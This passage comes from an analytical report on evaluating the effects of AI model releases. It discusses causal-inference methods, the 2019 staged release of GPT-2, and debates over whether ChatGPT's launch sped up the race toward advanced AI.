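The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researcher then keeps them fixed and continues to calculate the weighted mix after the event.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to word use. Early versions of ChatGPT strongly favoured certain words, such as "delve". To find out whether people had started to say these words aloud, the researchers transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts and used software to pick out unscripted conversation. For each word, they calculated the monthly share of episodes that contained it.

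For "delve", the researchers needed a mix of other words whose combined use had closely matched its use over the six years before ChatGPT. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, since speakers might swap one for another, and words that ChatGPT itself used much more or much less often than people do. From the rest, they took the 100 words with the most similar histories and used the method to calculate each word's weight in the mix.

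Yakura and colleagues list three assumptions:

- *No anticipation.* Speakers did not change their vocabulary before November 30, 2022 because they expected ChatGPT. This is very plausible.
- *A good prior fit.* The mix must follow the word closely over a long period, because a match over a few months could be luck. This is the reason for the six-year window.
- *No interference.* ChatGPT must not have changed the use of the donor words. The authors consider this the hardest assumption to defend, since ChatGPT may have shifted the whole language a little.

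In science and technology podcasts, "delve" occurred in about 44% more episodes than the mix predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%), averaged over months 13 to 18 after the release. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had favoured it. No donor word departed from its prediction after the release as strongly as "delve" did, relative to how well its mix had fitted before. The estimated increase was 32% in education podcasts, 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while the estimate for sport was slightly negative.

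Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its predicted level, reaching 35% below it in the general sample. By then, many people had heard that the word was a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. An evaluation would have shown a rise if it stopped in May 2024 but a fall if it covered only the most recent months.

A randomised experiment on 496 people supported the podcast data. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", and then described new pictures without it. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for words it had avoided. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how people talk. Getting that evidence took unusual luck, because "delve" was distinctive of one company's models during a period when one of them dominated the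 market. Fraud and hacking rarely leave traces that point so clearly to one company's models.

### Staggered and randomised access

A company can create a comparison group by giving a tool to some people before others. The petition website Change.org added an AI writing tool in 2023, and users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences on those weeks and checked the result with a synthetic control that included New Zealand and India.

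Access to the tool made the typical petition 49% longer and made petitions 23% more similar to each other. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. Independent raters judged the writing to be better, so anyone who had measured only writing quality would have expected this share to rise.

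The study measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access. If half of the people with access use a tool, and it affects nobody else, the average effect on users is twice the average effect of access.

Randomising access is stronger still, because if chance decides who gets the model, the two groups differ only by luck, and the effect is the difference between their average outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can still go wrong. People in the group without access may use a chatbot anyway, or get help from a colleague who has one. The developer may also update the model halfway through. Some of these problems can be solved by using the same model version throughout and randomising whole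 teams or classes instead of individuals.

Trial results date quickly, since a trial of one model doesn't measure its successor's effect. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, give conditions under which data from an old trial can narrow the range of possible effects of an updated model. Their method is for decision-support models, which give a user a definite prediction. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot because the output is so varied.

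A company has to set up a trial or a staggered launch before everyone has the model, which is a good reason to follow the advice in the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* to think about evaluation as early as possible. A staged release rarely produces a fair comparison unless it is designed to. If the first partners are large software firms with excellent security teams, they will suffer less from hackers than other firms, whether or not the model helped them.

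### Process tracing

Some questions concern a single event, such as whether ChatGPT caused Google to launch Bard earlier. No other companies can be combined into a good comparison for Google, but process tracing can still address such questions. The investigator writes down each step of the proposed causal explanation and works out what evidence it should have left, then does the same for rival explanations. Process tracing is a theory-based approach. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to evaluation, treats theory-based and experimental approaches as the two main kinds.

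Bayes' rule gives the weight of each piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the story is true ÷ chance of it if the story is false)

Suppose we start with even odds that ChatGPT hurried Google, then find a message from December 2022 ordering staff to bring a chatbot launch forward. If such a message is six times as likely to exist when ChatGPT hurried Google as when it didn't, the odds become 6 to 1. Bard's launch in March 2023 moves the odds much less, because it is also consistent with Google having been nearly ready anyway.

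A schedule written before November 30, 2022 would be more useful than either, because it would give a planned launch date to compare with the real one. Without such a schedule, process tracing can often show that a release influenced a rival, but not how many months it shifted the rival's launch. The method also depends on what companies disclose, and executives have reasons to remember their decisions favorably.

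### The effect of access and the effect of a release

Most of these studies measure the access effect, which is the difference between people who have a tool and people who don't, in a world where the tool already exists. The release effect is the difference that the company's decision to release the tool made to the whole world. The two effects can be very different, for three reasons.

Replaceability limits how much of a model's effect can be attributed to its release. Access to the model affects people for as long as they use it, but the release accounts only for the effect during the months before a rival would have launched an equivalent.

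A release also affects people who never use the model. When programmers take their questions to ChatGPT, Stack Overflow has fewer public answers for everyone else. Users' gains can cancel out, too. A job applicant with a chatbot may beat applicants without one, but giving every applicant a chatbot doesn't create more jobs. A trial that gives the chatbot to a few applicants would find a large benefit that disappears when everyone has it.

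Finally, a comparison between two groups misses any effect common to both. If ChatGPT's release led other companies to build stronger models sooner, that affected both Italian and French developers, so comparing them provides no evidence about whether the release sped up AI development. The Change.org study has a similar limit. Australians without the built-in tool could still use ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of adding one more tool rather than the effect of having chatbots at all.

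### Why worldwide frontier releases are harder

When a company releases a frontier model everywhere at once, almost no one is left without access to serve as a comparison group. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access to ChatGPT. These countries would make poor controls for France or the United States, and some of their residents get access through VPNs.

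Releases also come too close together for us to separate their effects. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so quarterly data contain about one observation between them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* estimated the effect of chatbots on study time using four different start dates, from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. All four showed a decline, and the estimates differed by only about 30%. This consistency strengthens the evidence that chatbots reduced study time, but it also means we can't tell from the data which release was responsible.

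Having many releases to choose from also makes it easier to find an effect by chance. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) started with seven candidate releases, settled on two, and tested 175 headline features against each. With 350 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about 17 apparent effects even if neither release had changed anything.

Anticipation was a small problem in evaluating ChatGPT, whose success surprised even OpenAI, but it is a larger problem now. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners two months before it released a model of the same class to everyone in June 2026. Those partners could fix software flaws in the meantime, so the period before June does not fully represent a world without such models.

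When a release takes effect slowly, a researcher has to project the old trend a long way ahead, and small errors add up. If the projected trend is wrong by half a percentage point a month, the estimate is off by 12 points after two years. In academic publishing, part of the delay comes from the time it takes to publish, since an article that appeared in 2023 may have been written before ChatGPT existed.

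None of these designs can measure a release's effect on rare disasters well. Suppose a release doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of no attack in three years is then 94%, compared with 97% without the release. These chances are so close that three years without an attack provide hardly any evidence that the release was safe. A reviewer has to look for more common warning signs, such as failed attempts, and estimate how often they would lead to a disaster.

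### The best design for each channel

| Channel | Strongest feasible design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Process tracing with rivals' dated plans | Companies keep most of these documents private |
| Misuse | Difference-in-differences between crimes that the model helps with a lot and a little | It measures only the gap between the two |
| Diffusion | Process tracing, using the dates on which other models reached the same capability and evidence of copying | Rivals may have reached it independently |
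| Benefits | Randomised or staggered access, scaled up by the number of users and the months gained | Effects on non-users are missing |

Comparing investment in AI with a synthetic control made from other technology sectors is a poor way to measure acceleration if investors moved money into AI from those sectors. Each dollar moved raises the AI figure and lowers the comparison, so the method can count it twice. An interrupted time series of AI investment avoids the double counting, but cannot separate the effect of one release from that of the next.

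Misuse of open-weight models leaves no operator's records, so investigators usually have to rely on crime statistics. Trials can measure how much faster people work with a model, but measuring what the saved time is worth to them requires other methods, such as choice experiments.

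## What did looking back at GPT-2 show?

GPT-2 is a useful first case because OpenAI held the model back for fear of misuse, released it in steps over nine months and published what it learned along the way. Several people who worked on it have since written about whether the caution was justified. None of them argues that GPT-2 did much damage, but they draw different lessons from that.

### Nine months of staged release

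OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more, though even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a paper but released only the smallest version of the model. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

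OpenAI had other reasons for withholding GPT-2 besides preventing misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected much stronger models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding some work back before doing so became important. They also expected Google to start talking about similar models soon, and wanted to frame the discussion first.

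According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF took no side on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without providing evidence.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it described the plan as a staged release for the first time, published the next size up, and shared the two largest versions with partners who studied AI and security. The third size came out in August with a six-month report, and the full model came out in November.

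| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI measured

The credibility scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how believable they found text from each version. When OpenAI published the full model, it wrote that the small gain of 0.19 points over the 774-million version had made it more inclined to release. But OpenAI had published the 774-million version just three months earlier. The gain over the 355-million version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. This is a small example of the moving baseline problem, since each release made the next one look like a minor step.

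Earlier Cornell work, which OpenAI cited in its August report, compared GPT-2 with real journalism. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for *New York Times* articles. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show readers. The 72% therefore measures what a person can do with GPT-2, which is the right measure if the worry is propaganda. However, propagandists could already write believable articles by hand. GPT-2 might have saved them labour, but a credibility rating cannot measure how much.

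A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models generated propaganda for each ideology. This showed that the misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or that the output would recruit anyone whom human-written propaganda would not.

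OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, and the detector classifies 95% of both human and GPT-2 posts correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 human posts, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, only about 9% of the flags in this example would be wrong. OpenAI accepted that 95% was too low for a detector to work on its own, but published it to help researchers, knowing that this would also help people evade it.

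OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat.

This finding is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI searched for misuse, it had published nothing larger than the 774-million-parameter version, so it was mostly observing the smaller models. It had also published those models as open weights, so it had no record of how people used them. If someone had used GPT-2 to write fake product reviews, OpenAI would have had to find those reviews among all the others online, with a detector it considered inadequate.

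### Who else could build it

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. This shows that others could reproduce the model, but criminals can't use a replica that stays inside a laboratory, so the date that matters for misuse is when somebody published one.

Shevlane traced this in detail. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built specifically to write fake news, so that researchers could study how to detect it. The team kept the largest version off the internet but sent it to researchers who asked by email. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called him to explain the possible misuses and did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine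 Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous, but that developers of future systems would need to feel free to take their time. Leahy changed his mind at once. (His model also turned out to be much worse than he had thought.)

Two graduate students at Brown University published a replica in August that performed almost as well as the full GPT-2. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2.

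Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" that kept comparable models from malicious users for about four to seven months. This is a reasonable estimate of what the delay achieved. Publishing the full version of GPT-2 in November can have added very little harm, because by then anyone could download an equivalent.

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspects that holding GPT-2 back encouraged people to copy it, and that fewer would have built replicas if OpenAI had simply published everything. Shevlane's interviews offer some support for this, since Leahy said that the mystery around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive. But the start-up Hugging Face held back its own larger model until OpenAI released one, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same even though it thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news. Extra replicas also cannot have made the model available sooner than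 publishing it in February would have done. If Clark is right, the drawback of the secrecy was that more people learned to build such models.

Withholding had other drawbacks. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that withholding these models was the biggest danger, because researchers could not then prepare defences against stronger ones. OpenAI did share the large versions with selected partners, so his objection applies mainly to researchers outside that group.

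### Three later readings

Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, concluded five years later that OpenAI had correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but not their timing. All the misuses it listed had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had feared. OpenAI had also failed to foresee people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which he considers probably the most disruptive use.

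He gives a convincing reason for the mistake about timing. OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few spammers or propagandists had anything like OpenAI's skills. Misuse grew once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. He also concedes much of EFF's criticism. For example, OpenAI had studied fake news articles but had run no experiment on impersonation before warning about it.

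Another of Clark's arguments is less persuasive. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later, and concludes that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. That is a good argument against withholding a model forever, but OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months. If the price fell at a steady rate, it fell by only a little more than half in that time.

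In a March 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its former belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, would arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise for AGI is to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI contrasted this with the gradual releases it now favours, which it calls "iterative deployment".

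Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. In posts quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that many security experts had thanked the company at the time and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

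The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified its decision by citing the risk of malicious use and the need for better publication norms, without mentioning AGI. The staff Shevlane interviewed did see GPT-2 partly as practice for stronger models, which fits OpenAI's later account. But people who expect steady, rapid progress also have a reason to practise early. Brundage's version is slightly oversimplified, since OpenAI did not commit to releasing the model in steps until May.

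OpenAI's recent practice also resembles what it did with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring, and concluded that the episode strengthened the case for iterative deployment.

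Brundage was more worried about future releases than about the historical record. He thought OpenAI was setting a standard that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could delay a release. If GPT-2 becomes the standard example of a false alarm, people could find it easier to dismiss the next warning. Whether we can call it a false alarm depends on what we can infer from the lack of harm.

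### Needless caution or caution that worked

Even if nobody misused GPT-2 between February and November 2019, that would be weak evidence about whether the caution was needed. We would be about as likely to see no misuse if the model was harmless as if it was dangerous and the caution worked.

Some invented numbers show how little it does. A reviewer starts with even odds that publishing the full model in February would have led to visible misuse. If it would have, the staged release had an 80% chance of preventing that misuse. If the model was harmless, there would be no misuse either way. By Bayes' rule, seeing none by November lowers the probability that the model was dangerous from 50% to only 44%:

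(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

A third explanation is that people did misuse GPT-2 and nobody noticed. Only better monitoring can fix this. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and could see how customers used it. OpenAI later reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. This would have been very hard to learn from GPT-2, because OpenAI was looking for the misuses it had predicted and had no records that might have revealed others.

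The years after November 2019 are more informative, because OpenAI was no longer withholding anything. Suppose a dangerous model had only a 20% chance of causing no visible misuse in those years. If the reviewer sees none, the probability that the model was dangerous falls from 44% to about 14%. Clark's retrospective suggests there was fairly little misuse in those years, although it is one insider's impression and not a systematic search.

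Publishing the full GPT-2 model in February would probably have done little direct harm, because Clark is probably right that it was too unreliable and awkward to be much use to criminals. The model may instead have been dangerous in February and safe by November because the nine-month delay gave people time to prepare. This is less likely, since the main defence that OpenAI developed in that time was a detector that it considered too inaccurate to use alone.

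That does not make the decision bad. thezvi agrees that the harm turned out to be "nothing", but argues that the purpose of releasing in steps was to test that theory while OpenAI could still stop. This is right about the full model, which OpenAI could have kept private if the smaller ones had caused trouble. It could not have withdrawn the smaller ones, because people had already downloaded them. The test also delayed the full model by up to nine months for everyone who would have used it well. Nobody has estimated how much benefit was lost to that delay, and without such an estimate it is as hard to prove that OpenAI was *too* cautious as it is to prove that its caution worked.

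## Did ChatGPT and later releases speed up the race?

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but gave its staff only two weeks to launch ChatGPT. Critics' most serious charge is that the ChatGPT launch set off a race among AI companies, which led them to build far more powerful systems sooner, before anyone knew how to make them safe.

That charge depends on a chain of causes. A successful launch draws investors into AI and pushes rivals to launch their own products. Some people start new companies, and others change jobs to join them. The extra money and people then have to speed up research enough that advanced AI arrives sooner. The evidence for the early links is good, but it gets much weaker towards the end of the chain. Competition can also do harm without making advanced AI arrive sooner, if companies spend less time on safety testing.

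### What companies did after the launch

OpenAI already believed it was in a race before ChatGPT existed. Kevin Roose described ChatGPT's origins in a February 2023 *New York Times* column, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints in full. By mid-November 2022, GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it early in 2023 along with a few chatbots. Then executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. Some executives feared that rivals would launch chatbots before GPT-4 came out, and they thought user feedback would help improve GPT-4. Some employees expected the product to flop, as a Meta chatbot had a few months earlier.

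The abandoned plan suggests what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it had kept to the plan, the first hugely popular chatbot would probably have arrived then and used a better model. So 15 weeks is a reasonable estimate of how much earlier such a chatbot arrived, unless launching ChatGPT changed GPT-4's release date.

Google reacted to ChatGPT within a month. According to *Neuron Makers*, *The New York Times* reported on December 21, 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, changed product plans and reassigned teams in response. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily operations years before, returned to review the AI strategy. Google would hardly have done all this if it had been following an existing schedule, so this is strong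 evidence that ChatGPT changed its plans, though it doesn't show by how many months. One participant in a 2023 online debate about OpenAI guessed that Google and others had been about six months from launching anyway.

After ChatGPT's release, Microsoft, which had struck a $1 billion deal with OpenAI in 2019, agreed to a new one worth $10 billion. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, and Elon Musk reportedly approached researchers about forming a laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT. In China, Baidu prepared a chatbot for March 2023. Gordon (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* that OpenAI had not made ChatGPT available in mainland China. Baidu was therefore probably copying a success abroad rather than defending its customers at home.

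ChatGPT may not have caused all of this. Microsoft already had a stake in OpenAI and good reason to invest more because GPT-4 was nearly finished. Anthropic would have needed money to train its next models anyway. Headlines about an arms race add little evidence, because journalists can see that companies are hurrying but not what they would have done without ChatGPT.

The link to safety work is harder to document. Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, called the competition a "race to the bottom" and worried that companies were launching products before anyone fully understood how people would use and misuse them. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considers what OpenAI would cut if a rival's release led it to launch its next model three months early. OpenAI would be more likely to cut red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or user testing than training,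 because its model would need to beat the rival's. This is plausible, but to confirm it we would need a company's testing schedules from before and after a rival's launch.

Anthropic could have launched Claude before ChatGPT but chose not to. In an online discussion of the company's record, one commenter credited it for this, since an early launch would probably have brought in a lot of investment. Another replied that OpenAI employees had found out what Claude could do anyway, and gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, keeping Claude private did less to slow the race than it appeared to. The rumour fits Roose's account of OpenAI's fear of being upstaged, but Roose does not say which rivals its executives had in mind.

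### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. RLHF trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Some people concerned about AI safety thought this research had done harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano later added a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

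A commenter, apparently the "Oliver" whom Christiano mentions in a footnote, disagreed, saying he thought ChatGPT alone had caused as much as $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable" and asked how much investment there was in total.

Oliver put the total at $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Oliver guessed that the total varies by about 50% between years, and that about half of this variation depends on how well particular products do. By these guesses, $50–125 billion of the variation depends on products, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. This share seemed reasonable to Oliver for the biggest AI product in years.

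Christiano then accepted the figure, since $10 billion is only 2–5% of such a large total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release, which he said he hadn't thought about much, was 1–4 weeks, while Oliver's was 8–16 weeks.

| Step | Christiano | Oliver |
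|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | $10 billion, accepted for the sake of argument | $10 billion |
| Share of the total | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar, compared with other AI spending | No adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
| Other effects | Some, not itemised | A small chance of a much fiercer race, and further investment that follows the first |
| Acceleration | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

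The multiplier of 3–5 accounts for more of the gap between Christiano's and Oliver's estimates than anything else. Using the middle of each range, the money alone saves 1.5 weeks by Christiano's figures, and a multiplier of 4 raises that to 6 weeks. The other effects then have to double that to reach 12 weeks, the middle of Oliver's range.

Oliver chose the multiplier because more of the new money would go directly into building general AI. The multiplier draws on an older guess, which Oliver described as random, that a dollar spent on general AI research speeds up progress ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If that is right and a tenth of all AI investment goes to such research, the average dollar does 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 times as much as a dollar spent on applications. About 52% of the extra money must then go to general AI research for it to be three times as effective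 as average, and about 94% for it to be five times as effective. If general AI research already gets a fifth of all investment, a multiplier of 3 requires 82%, and 5 is impossible. A multiplier of 3 is defensible, since Microsoft's $10 billion went to a company trying to build general AI, but 5 is hard to justify.

A less visible assumption matters about as much. Christiano noted that the number of weeks depends on how fast investment is growing. If an increase of *x* is permanent, and advanced AI arrives once yearly investment reaches some fixed level, then

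weeks saved = 52 × ln(1 + *x*) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If investment doubles every year, an extra 2–5% saves 1.5 to 3.7 weeks, which is close to Christiano's answer. If it grows by 20% a year, the same increase saves 6 to 14 weeks, which is close to Oliver's, without any multiplier. Extra money saves less time in a boom because investment would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries of $300,000, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. Their workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Oliver's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, which makes the increase due to ChatGPT about 7%. That would lengthen both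 estimates somewhat, but it wouldn't explain the difference between them.

Christiano also objected that Oliver's method could give every cause too much credit. GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's leadership and many other things affected investment, and their effects cannot all be huge. But he also pointed out that when causes are independent, their variances add up, not their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The $10 billion figure is therefore not absurd, though this is no evidence that it is right.

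The two also disagreed about how easily another company could have replaced ChatGPT. Christiano thought the launch mattered because the chatbot was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so anyone with a good enough model could have caused the same surprise, and GPT-4 probably would have. Oliver thought RLHF was essential, and that apart from OpenAI only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had built the means to do it. In early 2023 Oliver cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF had fewer obvious faults. Sydney is therefore weak evidence that RLHF was essential. OpenAI itself had the technique and was about to release GPT-4, so without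 ChatGPT a similar launch would have come soon after, whether or not rivals could copy the technique.

OpenAI's original plan allows a rough check on both estimates. If ChatGPT brought the first popular chatbot forward by 15 weeks, Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks implies that 7% to 27% of that speedup carried over to advanced AI. Oliver's range implies 53% to 107%. At the top of his range, the launch would have brought advanced AI forward by more than it did the chatbot, which could happen only if it made the race permanently faster. A few weeks seems more likely for the effect of the launch alone. A fiercer race could still have added much more, but neither Christiano nor Oliver had a good way to estimate how likely that was.

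### If Anthropic or OpenAI had never existed

A larger estimate comes from a comment on Karnofsky (2023), *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which considered how a successful and careful AI company might make AI safer. The commenter replied that such a company makes its rivals hurry, and guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by 3–5 months and prompted two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared. Most of the 3–5 months came from the commenter's belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic, and that without a close rival it could have stayed at each level for longer.

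Karnofsky replied that it is a big leap to conclude from a product coming out some months early that transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) will come equally early. Companies that were already active had enough money to work at nearly full speed during the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive if ChatGPT had never come out. If investors respond to the best AI they can see, ChatGPT's exact timing matters little, because GPT-4 followed so soon. But if money and talent need time to arrive once the excitement starts, an earlier start matters a lot. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was in between.

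The critic thought that 3–5 months was, if anything, too low because early investment compounds, but compounding alone doesn't lengthen a head start. If exponential growth starts three months earlier, it reaches every later level exactly three months earlier. The head start grows only if the growth rate rises, for example because companies continue to take bigger risks to keep up. The critic thought this had happened too, and cited OpenAI having to respond to a version of Claude that could read very long documents. But one such feature is poor evidence that the underlying research sped up.

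The critic's figure also overlaps with the estimates for ChatGPT, because the critic attributes ChatGPT's launch partly to Anthropic. Adding the 3–5 months for Anthropic to Oliver's 8–16 weeks would count some of the same acceleration twice.

In the 2023 debate about OpenAI, another commenter guessed that without the company's bets on larger models and on RLHF, something like ChatGPT would have arrived 3 to 7 years later. This estimates the effect of OpenAI's research, not of its decision to release. It assumes that few other organisations could have made those bets and that even fewer would have wanted to. Whether the bets also brought general AI closer depends on what limits progress. If the limit is the price of computing power, OpenAI only made early systems appear sooner, and general AI will arrive when computing gets cheap enough. If the limit is new ideas, finding one early makes everything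 after it arrive sooner. The commenter called both accounts false but thought the second was closer to the truth. Even on that view, withholding ChatGPT would have delayed only outsiders, because OpenAI's own researchers already had the ideas.

### Evidence from later releases

These estimates can only be checked indirectly, and investment totals are a poor check. By Oliver's own figures, investment ordinarily varies by $100–250 billion from year to year, 10 to 25 times the effect being estimated.

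Release dates are not precise enough to show a speedup of a few months either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months after GPT-4. If ChatGPT had sped up that work by 16 weeks, the gap would have been about 33 months without it. Nobody could say whether 29 or 33 months was more likely in ChatGPT's absence without seeing OpenAI's internal plans.

The companies did remain close competitors. On the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Quartz (2025) compared the race to musical chairs. DeepSeek had challenged OpenAI's lead in January 2025, GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August, and Google's Gemini 3 had received rave reviews in November.

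Critics of ChatGPT predicted a close race, but we would also expect one if many companies had wanted to race all along. Karnofsky argued roughly this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), saying that too many companies want to race for this to be a coordination problem. He worked at Anthropic by then, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but he had made a related point in 2023. He said he had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, than after it, because one more competitor made less difference once the race had started. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT probably did more to speed up the race than any single release since.

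DeepSeek's R1 is a cleaner test than ChatGPT in one respect, because markets reacted within days. According to Quartz, the model cost a fraction of what OpenAI's did, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for under $6 million. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, then fell sharply. Economists analyse such reactions with event studies, in which they predict how the share would have moved on those days from its past relationship with the wider market, and attribute the rest of the movement to the news. The period is so short that other events are unlikely to explain the difference.

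We can't tell from Nvidia's share price whether R1 sped up the race, because R1 could have reduced spending and still accelerated AI. Investors marked Nvidia down because they feared that companies would buy fewer chips, which, taken alone, suggests less investment in AI. But if good models suddenly cost much less to train, the same budget buys more progress, and more companies can afford to compete.

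There is better evidence that R1 changed a rival's launches. In late January 2025 Sam Altman praised the model in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would bring some of its own releases forward. Rivals rarely say this so directly, and Altman did so within days. He could have been trying to reassure investors, though, and he didn't say how much earlier the releases would come or whether OpenAI would change anything besides launch dates. The case therefore confirms that a release can hurry a competitor's products, as ChatGPT hurried Google's, but it doesn't show how a release affects research.

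### Whether earlier warning made up for it

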